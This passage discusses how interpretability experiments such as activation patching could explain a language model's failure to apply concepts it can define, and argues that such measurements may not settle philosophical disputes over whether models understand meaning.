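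Interpretability researchers could find out why a model fails to apply a concept it can define. They could record its activations while it defines "slant rhyme" correctly and while it misclassifies an example. If the concept's representation is missing during the misclassification, patching it in from the definition should improve the answer. If it is already there, the failure probably occurs later in the model's processing. If patching helps only when the representation comes from correctly classified examples, the model may have one representation for defining slant rhymes and another for recognising them.

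Experiments could show whether a model uses a memorised table or a general rule, and whether changing the model's belief about umbrellas changes the advice it gives. These results would matter to anyone who thinks understanding depends on how a system works.

Experiments wouldn't settle every disagreement about whether models understand. Suppose a model had a single France representation that met Harding's criteria, supported all the right inferences and matched the country's real geography. On an inferential role theory, the model would understand "France". Someone who thinks that meaning requires the intention to communicate could accept the same measurements and still disagree. The dispute would be about the meaning of "understand", and the best definition may depend on why we are asking. The model's mechanisms matter most if we want to know whether it will answer a new question about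 France correctly, but its intentions may matter more if we want to know whether it can make a promise.
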